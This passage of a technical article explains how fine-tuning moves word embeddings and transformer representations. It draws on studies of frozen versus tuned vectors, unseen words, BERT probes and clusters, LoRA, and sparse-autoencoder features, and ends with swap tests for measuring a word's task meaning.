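| Film reviews, five labels (SST-1) | 45.0 | 45.5 | 48.0 | 47.4 |
| Film reviews, two labels (SST-2) | 82.7 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 88.1 |
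| Subjective or objective | 89.6 | 93.0 | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| Type of question | 91.2 | 92.8 | 93.6 | 92.2 |
| Customer reviews | 79.8 | 84.7 | 84.3 | 85.0 |
| Opinion phrases | 83.4 | 89.6 | 89.5 | 89.4 |

On SST-2, tuning the vectors raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, or about seven of the 1,821 test sentences. The network with frozen vectors must have separated praise from blame nearly as well, even though its vectors for "good" and "bad" were still close neighbours. The new neighbour lists show that tuning moved the vectors, but the change evidently did little to improve accuracy. Starting from pretrained vectors instead of random ones raised accuracy much more, by 4.5 points when both versions were tuned. Tuning helped most, by 2.5 points, on the task with five labels, where the network had to distinguish degrees of praise and blame.

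A gap of 0.4 points could also be chance. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wallace (2015) trained Kim's kind of network many times with identical settings. On SST-2, the tuned version's average accuracy varied between 85.03% and 85.90% across runs. Kim had reduced this noise by giving his versions the same random starting values wherever he could. Zhang and Wallace also found that tuned vectors did better than frozen ones on all nine of their datasets, so the benefit is probably real, though Kim's SST-2 result alone would not establish it.

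The benefit also depends on what else the classifier can use. In *Re-embedding Words*, Labutov and Lipson (2013) tuned several sets of pretrained vectors on IMDB film reviews. Their method rewards vectors that predict the labels and subtracts a penalty of λ times the squared distance they have moved. With 20,000 training reviews, tuning one set raised accuracy from 73.4% to 81.2%. Random vectors tuned the same way reached 80.3%, so most of the improvement came from the labels. With only 500 reviews, pretrained vectors had a larger advantage over random ones, 74.8% to 72.9%.

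Labutov and Lipson then gave the classifier a second input, a list of which words each review contained, so it could learn a separate weight for every word instead of having to find one direction in the vector space that suited them all. With that list and 20,000 reviews, the classifier scored 86.15% whether or not the same pretrained vectors had been tuned, because it could learn each word's effect directly.

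### Moving only a few words

If most words have no special role in a task, there is little reason to move them. Zhang, Wu and Dou (2018), in *Delta Embedding Learning*, split each word's vector into a fixed pretrained part and a learned change:

**w** = **w**_unsup + **w**_Δ

The model minimises its ordinary error on the task plus a penalty on the changes:

loss = loss_task + c Σᵢ ‖**w**_Δ,ᵢ‖

The sum runs over all the words, and ‖**w**_Δ,ᵢ‖ is the distance that word i has moved. Because the penalty uses distance rather than squared distance, it pulls a word back with the same strength, c, however far the word has moved. A word stays at its pretrained position unless the combined pull from its occurrences in the task data is stronger than c. Labutov and Lipson's squared penalty pulls very weakly near the pretrained position, so even a weak pull from the task data moves a word slightly. The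 unsquared penalty is therefore much better at keeping most words fixed while allowing a few to move.

Zhang and colleagues compared frozen vectors, ordinary tuning and tuning with the penalty. They started from 100-dimensional GloVe vectors. These are the results for c = 0.0001, again in percentages:

| Task | Frozen | Tuned | Tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels (rt-polarity) | 76.66 | 78.61 | 79.30 |
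| Film reviews, five labels | 66.72 | 68.43 | 67.97 |
| Reading comprehension, exact answers (SQuAD) | 67.94 | 64.29 | 68.45 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 59.7 | 57.2 | 60.6 |

Ordinary tuning did better than freezing on the two sets of film reviews but worse on the other two tasks. The researchers attribute the worse results to overfitting. The penalty gave the best result on three of the four tasks, and a weaker penalty reached 68.96% on the fourth. The paper gives a single figure for each setting, and differences of less than a point, such as 78.61 versus 79.30, are within the variation that Zhang and Wallace found between identical runs on similar data.

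The rt-polarity reviews come from the same collection as Kim's MR data, and the network follows his design. Tuning added nearly two points here but only half a point in Kim's experiment. The pretrained vectors may explain the difference, since Kim's had 300 dimensions and could have contained more of the contrast before tuning.

The learned changes also show which words a task moved most. For sentiment, these included "neither", "bore", "lacking", "worst", "suffers", "interesting", "fun" and "smart". For reading comprehension, they included "why", "what", "whose", "called" and "occupation", which help identify what a question asks for and where the answer might be. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, they included "not", "nothing", "because" and "only". "TV" was also among the words that moved most in the sentiment task, although it is not a word of praise or blame. Film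 reviewers may have compared disappointing films to television, and the model may have learned that association from them.

The paper also lists the neighbours of "not", leaving out words with no positive or negative tone. Before training, they included the positive words "good", "always", "clearly", "definitely", "well" and "able", and the negative words "nothing", "yet" and "none". After training, the only positive word left was "sure", and the negative neighbours also included "bad", "lack", "unable", "impossible" and "unfortunately", among others. A single static vector can place "not" among negative words, but the rest of the network has to determine what "not" negates in a sentence.

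Tuning hardly changed the general similarity between word vectors. Zhang and colleagues tested the vectors from the reading-comprehension model on 13 lists of human similarity ratings, and no score differed from the original by more than 0.015, with or without the penalty. On SimLex-999, where vectors score lower if they place opposites close together, the score was 0.292 for the original vectors, 0.304 after ordinary tuning and 0.295 after tuning with the penalty. QVEC, which compares vectors with linguists' annotations of words, gave 0.3754 for both the original vectors and those tuned with the penalty, and 0.3727 after ordinary tuning.

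These scores are good evidence that the general arrangement of the vocabulary survives this kind of tuning. Because each score summarises many pairs, it is much weaker evidence about any particular word, and it can stay almost constant while the few words that matter most to a task move a long way. The researchers chose the reading-comprehension model for these tests because sentiment training tunes fewer words and affects the vocabulary as a whole less visibly.

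### Words that are missing from the task data

The gradient formula has one term for each occurrence of a word, so a word that never occurs in the task data has no gradient. *Ember* (2026), which proposes a new training algorithm, gives the general form of a word's expected gradient as p_i **μ**_i, where p_i is the word's frequency and **μ**_i is the average push it receives when it occurs. A word can therefore stay in place either because it is absent from the data or because its pushes cancel, as they do for "film", however common it may be.

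Rare words are in nearly the same situation. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that, under its assumptions, a token that occurs once in a language model's training data receives less than a hundred-thousandth of the squared gradient that a common token receives.

The two routes give identical outputs for "good" and "bad" but can give quite different ones for a word that never appears in the training reviews. Suppose "superb" is such a word and starts at (1, 0.12), almost on top of "good". If training freezes the vectors and sets **u** to (0, 50), "superb" scores 6 and has a 0.998 probability of being positive. The classifier handles it correctly because it has learned to use a direction that "superb" shares with "good". If training instead moves "good" to (1, 1) and leaves **u** at (0, 5), "superb" keeps its original vector and scores only 0.6, a probability of 0.65. Its cosine with "good" falls from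 nearly 1 to 0.79.

*Word Vectors II*, a set of Stanford lecture notes (Mundra, Peng and colleagues, 2019), illustrates a worse outcome. "TV" and "telly" appear in the training data, but "television" appears only in the test data. Before retraining, the classifier labels all three words correctly. Retraining moves the vectors for "TV" and "telly" and shifts the boundary between the labels, but the vector for "television" stays where it was and ends up on the wrong side. For this reason, the notes advise against retraining word vectors on small datasets.

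Madhyastha, Bansal and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping Unseen Words to Task-Trained Embedding Spaces*, tried to solve this problem for a parser, a program that works out the grammatical relations between words in a sentence. They trained the parser on newspaper text and tested it on emails, reviews, blogs and other web text, where about 7% to 11% of the vocabulary was new. They then trained a small network to predict a word's tuned vector from its pretrained one, using words from the parser's training text as examples, and applied it to the new words. In web sentences with at least one new word, the share of words that the parser attached correctly rose from 82.1% to 83.2%. The mapping corrected the parse of a sentence with the unseen word "attempted", but it sometimes introduced errors, as in a sentence with "google". The experiment shows that training moves words in partly predictable ways,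 since otherwise the network could not have learned to imitate the moves.

Words absent from the training text do not always keep their original vectors. Some training methods shrink every vector slightly at each step, which shortens an absent word's vector without changing its direction. A more important exception is language models that use one table of vectors both for their input and for predicting the next word. Prediction assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary, so training also adjusts the vectors of absent words. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compared shared and separate tables in OLMo-1B, an open language model. After 20 billion tokens of training, separate input vectors had barely changed in length, while shared vectors had changed substantially and closely resembled output vectors.

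A sentiment classifier with its own classification head predicts only labels, so this exception does not apply to it. Fine-tuning a transformer can still change how it treats a word absent from the training data, because the layers above the word's unchanged input vector may have changed.

### A different label or a different sense

A vector may also need to change because the task's texts use the word in another sense. *Topic Sensitive Attention on Generic Corpora Corrects Sense Bias in Pretrained Embeddings* (Piratla, Sarawagi and Chakrabarti, 2019) gives the example of "cat" and "print", which are more similar in writing about the Unix operating system than in Wikipedia. In Unix, "cat" is a command that displays a file's contents. "Charge" and "potential" are also more closely related in physics than in general text.

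"Good" and "bad", by contrast, keep their ordinary senses in a film review, and the pretrained vectors describe their use there reasonably well. Training separates them because the label depends on the contrast between them. In Labutov and Lipson's example, "dramatic" and "pleasant" might both suggest a good film but could have opposite effects in judging a dating profile. A pretrained embedding has only one cosine for the pair, so it cannot match both tasks.

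The two kinds of change need different remedies. Piratla and colleagues trained word vectors on small collections of online forum posts, about a megabyte per topic, and tested how well the vectors could identify duplicate questions. They measured AUC, the chance that a real duplicate ranks above a pair of unrelated questions, where 50% is guessing. For the Unix forum, vectors trained from scratch on the posts scored 85.4%, and vectors from Wikipedia scored 7.1 points lower. Training the Wikipedia vectors further on the posts only brought them level with the vectors trained from scratch. Training on the posts together with relevant Wikipedia articles added a further 2.1 points.

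The researchers concluded that a static vector may lose a word's less common senses because the dominant sense overwhelms them during pretraining. Training on more text that uses the right sense can restore them, but adjusting the finished vector may not. Contextual vectors reduce the problem without removing it. Further training on forum posts raised BERT's F1 score on the same task from 82.7 to 83.5 for Unix and from 85.3 to 89.2 for video games. Piratla and colleagues deliberately left out sentiment classification across domains because it benefits mainly from sharing words of praise and blame, and less from learning the right sense of an ambiguous word.

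Some methods adapt word vectors to a task's labels and its texts at the same time. *A Simple and Effective Approach for Fine Tuning Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (Al-Khatib and El-Beltagy, 2019) continues word2vec-style training on the task's own texts, but treats each text's label as an extra neighbouring word. "Good" and "bad" rarely share a label in sentiment data, so their vectors should move apart. The labels have less effect on words that occur evenly across them. But the vectors also adapt to the other words in the new texts, so a word could move because of its label, its sense in those texts, or both.

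Shuffling the labels and retraining would help tell these apart. Movement caused by a real connection between words and labels should largely disappear, while "cat" should still move towards "print".

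## Where task meaning sits in a fine-tuned transformer

A transformer fine-tuned on film reviews can learn to separate "good" from "bad" in its static input vectors, in any of the layers above them, or in the classification head. The input vectors usually change least.

### A word's path through the layers

BERT starts by looking up each word's static vector in a table and adding information about the word's position. Each layer then computes an update from all the vectors in the text and adds it to the word's current vector. Leaving out some rescaling steps,

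**h**ₗ = **h**ₗ₋₁ + **δ**ₗ

where **h**ₗ is the word's vector after layer l and **δ**ₗ is that layer's update.

The embedding table mixes a word's senses together. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, found "lawsuit", "suited" and "slacks" among the nearest neighbours of "suit" in BERT's table. To see which layers separate these senses, they trained a probe for each of 34 semantic classes at every layer, using Wikipedia sentences in which each target word was labelled with its class. "Apple", for example, is an organisation in a sentence about its shares and a food in one about its juice. The probes' score rose by four points between the first layer and the second, then more slowly, and levelled off near the top. Most of the benefit of context came from the nearest few words on either side.

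Fine-tuning can change what happens along this path without changing the table. In the earlier toy example, "good" had the vector (10, 1) and "bad" had (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. Suppose fine-tuning changes one layer so that its update adds nine times the vector's second number to that number. The vectors then leave that layer as (10, 10) and (10, −10), which are at right angles, while the vectors in the table are still almost identical.

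The vector for "good" that leaves the top layer may not matter either. In the standard design for a BERT classifier, the head's only input is the top-layer vector of a special marker that BERT adds to the start of every text. "Good" can affect the label only if attention carries information from its vector into the marker's vector, in the top layer or lower down. With this design, a researcher who measures the distance between "good" and "bad" after the top layer is comparing vectors that have no effect on the label. These vectors can still offer clues, because the same weights compute the marker's vector.

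### Fine-tuning with a frozen table

The embedding table tends to change little partly because training a classifier updates a word's row only when the word occurs in the data, whereas every word in every text contributes to the gradient for a layer's weights. Fine-tuning also makes few passes through the data and uses a low learning rate. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues made at most five passes, with a learning rate (η in the earlier formula) of 0.00005.

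Many developers do not train the table at all. A popular method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a pretrained weight table W and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B can be 4,096 by 8 and A can be 8 by 4,096, which makes 65,536 numbers to train, or about 0.4% as many. Developers commonly apply LoRA to weights inside the layers and leave the word table frozen.

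This seems to have little downside. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 12 language models of roughly seven to nine billion parameters on ten datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They then mapped 757 of the resulting models by the probabilities each assigned to text. On this map, models followed almost the same paths during training with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. However, the map mainly sorts models by family, so it could miss finer differences, such as a change in how a model treats a few words.

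In an older experiment, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, 2020) froze BERT's embedding table together with a growing number of its 12 layers, starting from the bottom, and fine-tuned the rest. Accuracy on MNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, held up until the freezing reached the last two layers. Performance on SQuAD, the reading-comprehension task, fell noticeably once three or fewer layers could change. Performance on parsing fell sooner.

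In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) tried roughly the reverse. They trained the word table and a small output head while freezing the layers in between. The task was to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" by picking out words from a sentence. Their largest model scored 44.7 out of 100 this way, compared with 65.8 when they trained everything and 26.1 when the frozen layers had random weights. A better table could not make up the difference between partial and full training, because a table supplies the same vectors for "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog", and who bit whom has to be computed in the layers. The models were small, with at most 57 million parameters in their layers. A sentiment classifier would probably gain more from a retrained table, since single words are often strong clues to the label.

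### What BERT kept after fine-tuning

Merchant and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning erased what BERT had learned about language. They trained new probes on the vectors of each fine-tuned model and compared their scores with those for pretrained BERT. The table shows five of the eight properties they tested. The last column shows how much worse a probe did with only BERT's input vectors.

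| Property | Pretrained BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Input vectors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 | −8.99 |
| Type of phrase | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 | −24.13 |
| Who did what to whom | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 | −13.57 |
| Which phrases refer to the same thing | 95.72 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 | −5.82 |
| Relation between two nouns | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 | −20.68 |

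Scores fell in 21 cases across the eight properties and three tasks, by less than two points in 17 of them. Scores varied by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model, so many of the losses could be due to chance. Training BERT to parse produced the largest change, making phrase types easier to read from its vectors. This is unsurprising because parsing depends on phrase types.

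These results are good evidence that grammatical information survives. They are weaker evidence that the general meaning of words does, because none of the eight properties concerns whether two words are synonyms or opposites. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues used semantic classes, which are closer to general meaning. After they fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, the film-review task, newly trained probes classified words into those classes almost as well as before.

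To find out where fine-tuning changed the vectors, Merchant and colleagues computed the cosine between every pair of 5,000 tokens in context, first in pretrained BERT and then in a fine-tuned model. They then correlated the two sets of cosines layer by layer. A correlation of 1 would mean that fine-tuning left the pattern of similarities unchanged. For the MNLI model, the correlation was still 0.84 in the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to pretrained BERT through layer 7 and then diverged steeply, while the parsing model began to diverge at layers 4 and 5.

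The figure of 0.84 comes from Wikipedia sentences, which resemble BERT's pretraining text. When the researchers used sentence pairs from MNLI instead, the fine-tuned model's vectors differed much more from the originals. The SQuAD model behaved in the same way. Fine-tuning therefore changed BERT more on the kind of text used in the task, so a study that examined only encyclopedia sentences would underestimate the change. A sentiment classifier might likewise represent "good" much as pretrained BERT does when the word appears in a history article, but quite differently when it appears in a film review, though the study did not include a sentiment task.

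### Clusters that follow the labels

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*. They fine-tuned BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT on SST-2, MNLI and hate-speech detection. They then grouped the contextual vectors in each layer into 600 clusters instead of training probes. Each vector starts in its own cluster, and the procedure repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters.

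They counted a cluster as matching a part of speech if at least 95% of its words had that part of speech. They ignored clusters with five or fewer different words, which can match a category by luck. The same rule applied to three other kinds of linguistic label. These are the percentages of clusters, over all layers, that matched some category before and after fine-tuning on SST-2:

| | BERT before | BERT after | XLM-RoBERTa before | XLM-RoBERTa after |
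|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 17.6 | 11.2 | 20.6 | 15.1 |
| Semantic tag | 23.5 | 17.0 | 22.6 | 18.0 |
| Position in a phrase | 27.3 | 21.4 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| Detailed grammatical category | 20.6 | 15.1 | 17.9 | 15.2 |

The losses were concentrated near the output. In BERT's last layers, fewer than 5% of clusters still matched a part of speech. ALBERT lost far more, with matches to semantic tags falling from 27.3% to 5.3%. It uses the same weights in every layer, so it cannot adapt its upper layers without changing the lower ones.

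The top layers of the sentiment models had positive and negative clusters in place of the grammatical ones. Durrani and colleagues called a cluster positive if at least 95% of the word occurrences in it came from sentences labelled positive, and defined negative clusters in the same way. The pretrained models had no such clusters in any layer. The hate-speech models developed similar ones, but the MNLI models did not, perhaps because an MNLI label depends much more on how two sentences relate than on individual words.

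The words in a positive cluster may not have become positive for the model. The definition of a positive cluster uses the label of the whole sentence, and by the top layers a word's vector may contain information about the whole sentence. If a review is full of praise, the vector for "camera" could end up beside the vector for "superb" just because both words occur in that review. A better test, which the study did not include, would take "good" from negative reviews, such as "a good cast in a dreadful film", and check whether its vectors joined the positive or the negative clusters.

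The paper includes an experiment that partly answers the objection. The researchers took words from the top five clusters for each label and put them, one at a time, in front of sentences that the model had given the opposite label. This reversed between 41% and 45% of predictions in the BERT sentiment model, and between 69% and 77% in ALBERT. Neutral words such as "camera" would probably not do that, so these clusters must contain many words that strongly affect predictions on their own. But the paper does not report how often words from neutral clusters reverse a prediction, and the five strongest clusters may not be typical.

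The number of positive and negative clusters did not reliably indicate which label a model would predict more often. Negative clusters dominated BERT's last two layers, while ALBERT had more positive clusters than negative ones. Yet on 37,000 randomly chosen sentences, BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT all predicted "negative" between 64% and 70% of the time.

Some of the cluster changes may also be noise. A tiny shift in a few vectors can alter an early merge and every later merge that builds on it. Even in the embedding layer, only 52% of BERT's clusters had a match in the SST-2 model, although Merchant and colleagues found very little change near the input in their models. One way to estimate the noise would be to add small random changes to the pretrained vectors, cluster them again and count how many clusters still matched. Durrani and colleagues give no such baseline, and they compare the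 pretrained models with themselves only to see how clusters change from layer to layer. They also repeated the analysis with 1,000 clusters and saw the same patterns, so the choice of 600 does not explain the changes.

Noise is a weaker explanation for the loss of grammatical clusters, because unstable clustering should not consistently lower the match with four sets of linguistic labels. The clusters also clearly change with the task. Fine-tuning BERT to label parts of speech raised the share of matching clusters to about 84%, compared with at most 23% in any layer of the pretrained model.

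### How information can survive in a rearranged space

The probes suggest that fine-tuning preserves linguistic information, while the clusters suggest that it removes much of that information from the top layers. Both can be right, because a probe can rely on differences too small to have much effect on which vectors are close together.

Suppose that a word's vector has just two numbers, one for its part of speech and one for the sentiment of the review:

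| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noun in a positive review | (3, 0.5) | (3, 10) |
| Noun in a negative review | (3, −0.5) | (3, −10) |
| Verb in a positive review | (−3, 0.5) | (−3, 10) |
| Verb in a negative review | (−3, −0.5) | (−3, −10) |

Before fine-tuning, the two nouns are 1 unit apart and each is at least 6 units from either verb, so clustering the words into two groups separates nouns from verbs. After fine-tuning, the nouns are 20 units apart, while the noun and the verb from positive reviews are still only 6 apart, so the same clustering separates words from positive reviews from words from negative ones. A probe that checks whether the first number is above zero identifies every noun both before and after fine-tuning. But if the classification head uses only the second number, part of speech has no effect on the output.

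Fine-tuning can also move information to different directions in the vector space. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues tested this by taking probes trained on pretrained BERT to distinguish classes of meaning, such as organisations and foods, and applying them to fine-tuned models. After BERT was fine-tuned to label parts of speech, the old probes' score in the top layer fell from 0.835 to 0.072. New probes trained on the fine-tuned vectors scored 0.735, so most of the information was still there, but in a form the old probes could not detect. The remaining loss of 0.1 was probably real. The researchers suggest that grammatical information had displaced some of the semantic information in the upper layers.

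The old probes lost less accuracy after fine-tuning on SST-2 or paraphrase recognition than after fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging. In the first two tasks, the head takes only the marker's vector as input, so training affects the other words' vectors less directly. A part-of-speech tagger labels every word directly from that word's top-layer vector.

An explanation that relies on nearest neighbours is more fragile than a probe, because the neighbours can change completely while the information a probe detects remains. A successful probe therefore does not justify treating a fine-tuned model's neighbour lists as a guide to general meaning.

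### Stretched spaces and misleading cosines

In the invented example, the cosine between the two nouns falls from 0.95 to −0.83, because fine-tuning has stretched the space along the direction that represents sentiment. The cosine between the noun and the verb in positive reviews rises from −0.95 to 0.83. Neither change removes information about parts of speech.

Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, measured stretching in BERT and RoBERTa. They fine-tuned both models to rate how similar two sentences are. The models average the word vectors in each sentence and use the cosine between the two averages as the rating. For each main direction **d** in the space, the researchers computed

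F(**d**) = Σᵢ exp(**d** · **w**ᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the word vectors **w**ᵢ. Dividing the smallest F by the largest gives a number close to 1 if the vectors spread evenly in all directions, and close to 0 if the space is very stretched. For BERT it was 0.000011 before fine-tuning and 0.0041 after, so fine-tuning made the space slightly more even but left it extremely stretched. There were also more long directions than before. After the researchers removed the 12 longest, the measure was 0.59 for pretrained BERT and only 0.22 for the fine-tuned model.

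Removing the 12 longest directions raised the correlation with human judgements, multiplied by 100, from 54.1 to 69.2 for pretrained BERT, but lowered it from 84.4 to 82.1 for the fine-tuned model. These directions had mostly made the ratings less accurate before fine-tuning, but afterwards they carried information about the task. When the researchers removed the 700 shortest of the fine-tuned model's 768 directions, the score was still 82.9. They conclude that fine-tuned models rely heavily on a few of the longest directions. However, the score fell only 2.3 points without the 12 longest, which suggests that the useful information is spread over more directions, perhaps several dozen.

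The standard advice is to correct for dominant dimensions before comparing contextual vectors. This correction makes cosines from a pretrained model a better measure of general similarity, but it may remove part of what a fine-tuned model learned.

The study covers only one task, which is unusual because the training rewarded the model for producing the right cosines. A sentiment classifier isn't trained this way, so its cosines could be less closely related to its output. The training method matters too. *On the Relation Between Fine-Tuning, Topological Properties, and Task Performance* (Yavas, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of teaching language models to distinguish word senses. Vectors that had only become better aligned with the senses did worse on tasks. The best-performing vectors were both aligned with the senses and spread evenly through the space.

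### Newer models, feature by feature

BERT is small and old by current standards, and most recent studies examine models that generate text. Several compare a model's features before and after fine-tuning. Features are directions in the vector space that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers find them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses each vector as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary.

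Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google, on four tasks. He took the vectors for the same texts before and after training and compared them in two ways: directly, and after converting them into features from a dictionary of 262,144. These are the average cosines at an early and a late layer of the 26:

| Task | Vectors, layer 7 | Vectors, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
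|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Maths problems | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Using software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Both measures show more change in the later layer, as in BERT. Chopra concludes that the features change a lot even though the cosines between the vectors stay close to 1. But when two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.96, the difference between them is still 28% as long as either one. Features also switch on only above a threshold, so a small shift in a vector can turn several on or off. The study has no control that shifts the original vectors by the same amount in random directions, which would show how far the feature cosines fall for that reason alone.

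Chopra also reports that training on harmful requests is an exception because it disrupts more features in layer 7 (30) than in layer 22 (10). He looked for directions of change that disrupted unusually many features and counted the ten most affected features for each, so these totals mean only that he found three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. The cosines in the table, however, show the usual pattern for this task, with much more change in layer 22.

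Studies of larger models support the finding that change grows towards the output. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, similarity between the two versions, measured on a scale where 1 means identical patterns, stayed above 0.98 through layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. When the researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model themselves, the attention weights also changed more towards the output, about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones.

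But training does not necessarily help most in the layers that change most. Zhao, Gong and colleagues divided each model's layers into five blocks and applied LoRA to selected blocks, keeping the number of trainable weights about the same. With the 7-billion-parameter model, training a single inner block gave 37.5% on maths problems, compared with 28% for training all the layers. In the smallest model, training only the top block gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all the layers. Choosing the best of several blocks probably exaggerates its advantage, but the top block also did poorly when they used ten blocks and a different task. Similarly, in Harada and colleagues' fine-tuned models, weights changed most near the output, but improvements in performance correlated most strongly with the size of the changes about 60% of the way up.

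One reason is that changes accumulate. If fine-tuning alters the update in layer 20, the difference stays in the word's vector through the later layers unless one of them cancels it, so the vectors near the output reflect changes made throughout the model. In Merchant and colleagues' freezing experiment, by contrast, BERT could learn MNLI by changing only its top few layers. This contrast may come from the tasks. A classifier can often select information that the pretrained layers already supply, whereas solving a maths problem may require different intermediate steps.

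Whether fine-tuning creates new features or reuses old ones is harder to establish. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for both models. Each feature has a vector **b** for the pretrained model and a vector **c** for the chat model. The usual score for how far a feature belongs to the chat model is

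½ [1 + (‖**c**‖ − ‖**b**‖) / max(‖**c**‖, ‖**b**‖)]

A score of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a score of 1 means only the chat model appears to use it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the method to fine-tuning on narrow tasks, presents a similar ratio of the two lengths.

With the original training method, 3,176 features seemed unique to the chat model, but most were artefacts. The method penalises the total length of **b** and **c**, so if the pretrained model uses a feature only weakly, training can shrink **b** to zero. The pretrained model may also represent the same concept through a combination of other features. Minder and colleagues checked for both problems by measuring how much each supposedly new feature helped reconstruct the pretrained model's vectors. A different training method, which keeps only the most active features and does not penalise length,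 largely avoided these errors. The features that were still unique to the chat model included ones for false information, personal questions and reasons to refuse a request.

These results suggest that a feature that looks new after fine-tuning often existed before it, which is consistent with the BERT probes. But the comparison used only the model's middle layer, and pretrained and fine-tuned models tend to differ most closer to the output.

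## Testing a word's meaning by swapping it for another

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to examine a model's internal vectors. To find out whether a word affects the model's decision, they have to look at the output, as they do in a swap test.

### Two measures of similarity

The general similarity of words a and b is the cosine between their pretrained vectors:

G(a, b) = cos(**a**, **b**)

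Their task similarity comes from a swap test on N sentences, s₁ to s_N, each with a slot that either word can fill:

T(a, b) = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ |f(sᵢ, a) − f(sᵢ, b)|

Here f is the probability the model gives to one label, such as "positive". T is 1 if swapping the words never changes this probability, and 0 if every swap changes it from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

The two scales are not comparable. A cosine of 0.6 may be high or unremarkable, depending on the vectors, while a task similarity of 0.6 means that a swap moves the probability by 40 points on average, which is a lot. It makes more sense to call a pair's similarity high or low compared with other pairs measured in the same way. This gives four combinations, illustrated here with a classifier that labels hotel reviews positive or negative:

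| | High task similarity | Low task similarity |
|---|---|---|
| High general similarity | "awful" and "terrible" | "clean" and "dirty" |
| Low general similarity | "refund" and "cockroach" | "bargain" and "cockroach" |

Word pairs help distinguish general meaning from task meaning when the pretrained embeddings and the classifier disagree about them. For example, "clean" and "dirty" have similar embeddings but the classifier separates them, while it treats "refund" and "cockroach" as similar even though their embeddings differ. Pairs on which the two measures agree reveal little, such as "awful" and "terrible", which are similar on both, or "bargain" and "cockroach", which differ on both.

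Pairs like "refund" and "cockroach", which have low general similarity but high task similarity, need an extra check. "Spoon" and "corridor" would show the same pattern, but only because neither word affects the label much. Comparing each word with a neutral one shows whether the two words share an effect on the label or have little effect at all.

### Two worked examples

All the numbers in these examples are invented. Suppose "clean" and "dirty" have a cosine of 0.75, and the classifier gives these probabilities of a positive review:

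| Sentence | clean | dirty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room was ___. | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| We found the bathroom ___ when we arrived. | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| The sheets were not ___. | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| There were ___ towels outside the door. | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.46 |

The average change is 0.69, so the task similarity is only 0.31.

"Refund" and "cockroach" have a cosine of 0.05 in this example. "Breakfast" serves as the neutral word:

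| Sentence | refund | cockroach | breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|
| We asked the manager about the ___. | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| My wife still talks about the ___. | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| The ___ took up most of the morning. | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The task similarity of "refund" and "cockroach" is 0.94. Both are much less similar to "breakfast", at 0.52 and 0.46 respectively, so both words do lower the score. Guests mention refunds and cockroaches mostly when they complain, and the classifier has learned to treat both words as negative.

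*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018) used swap tests like these to compare each system's scores for template sentences that differ in one word, such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". Its test for gender alone compared 1,584 pairs of scores for each system.

### Why "nobody" and "sleeping" signal contradiction

The best-documented real examples of unrelated words with similar task meanings come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To build SNLI, an NLI dataset, researchers showed paid workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

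In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. The label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so a classifier that never saw the premise should have done no better than guessing.

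To find the words that gave the labels away, they computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) ]

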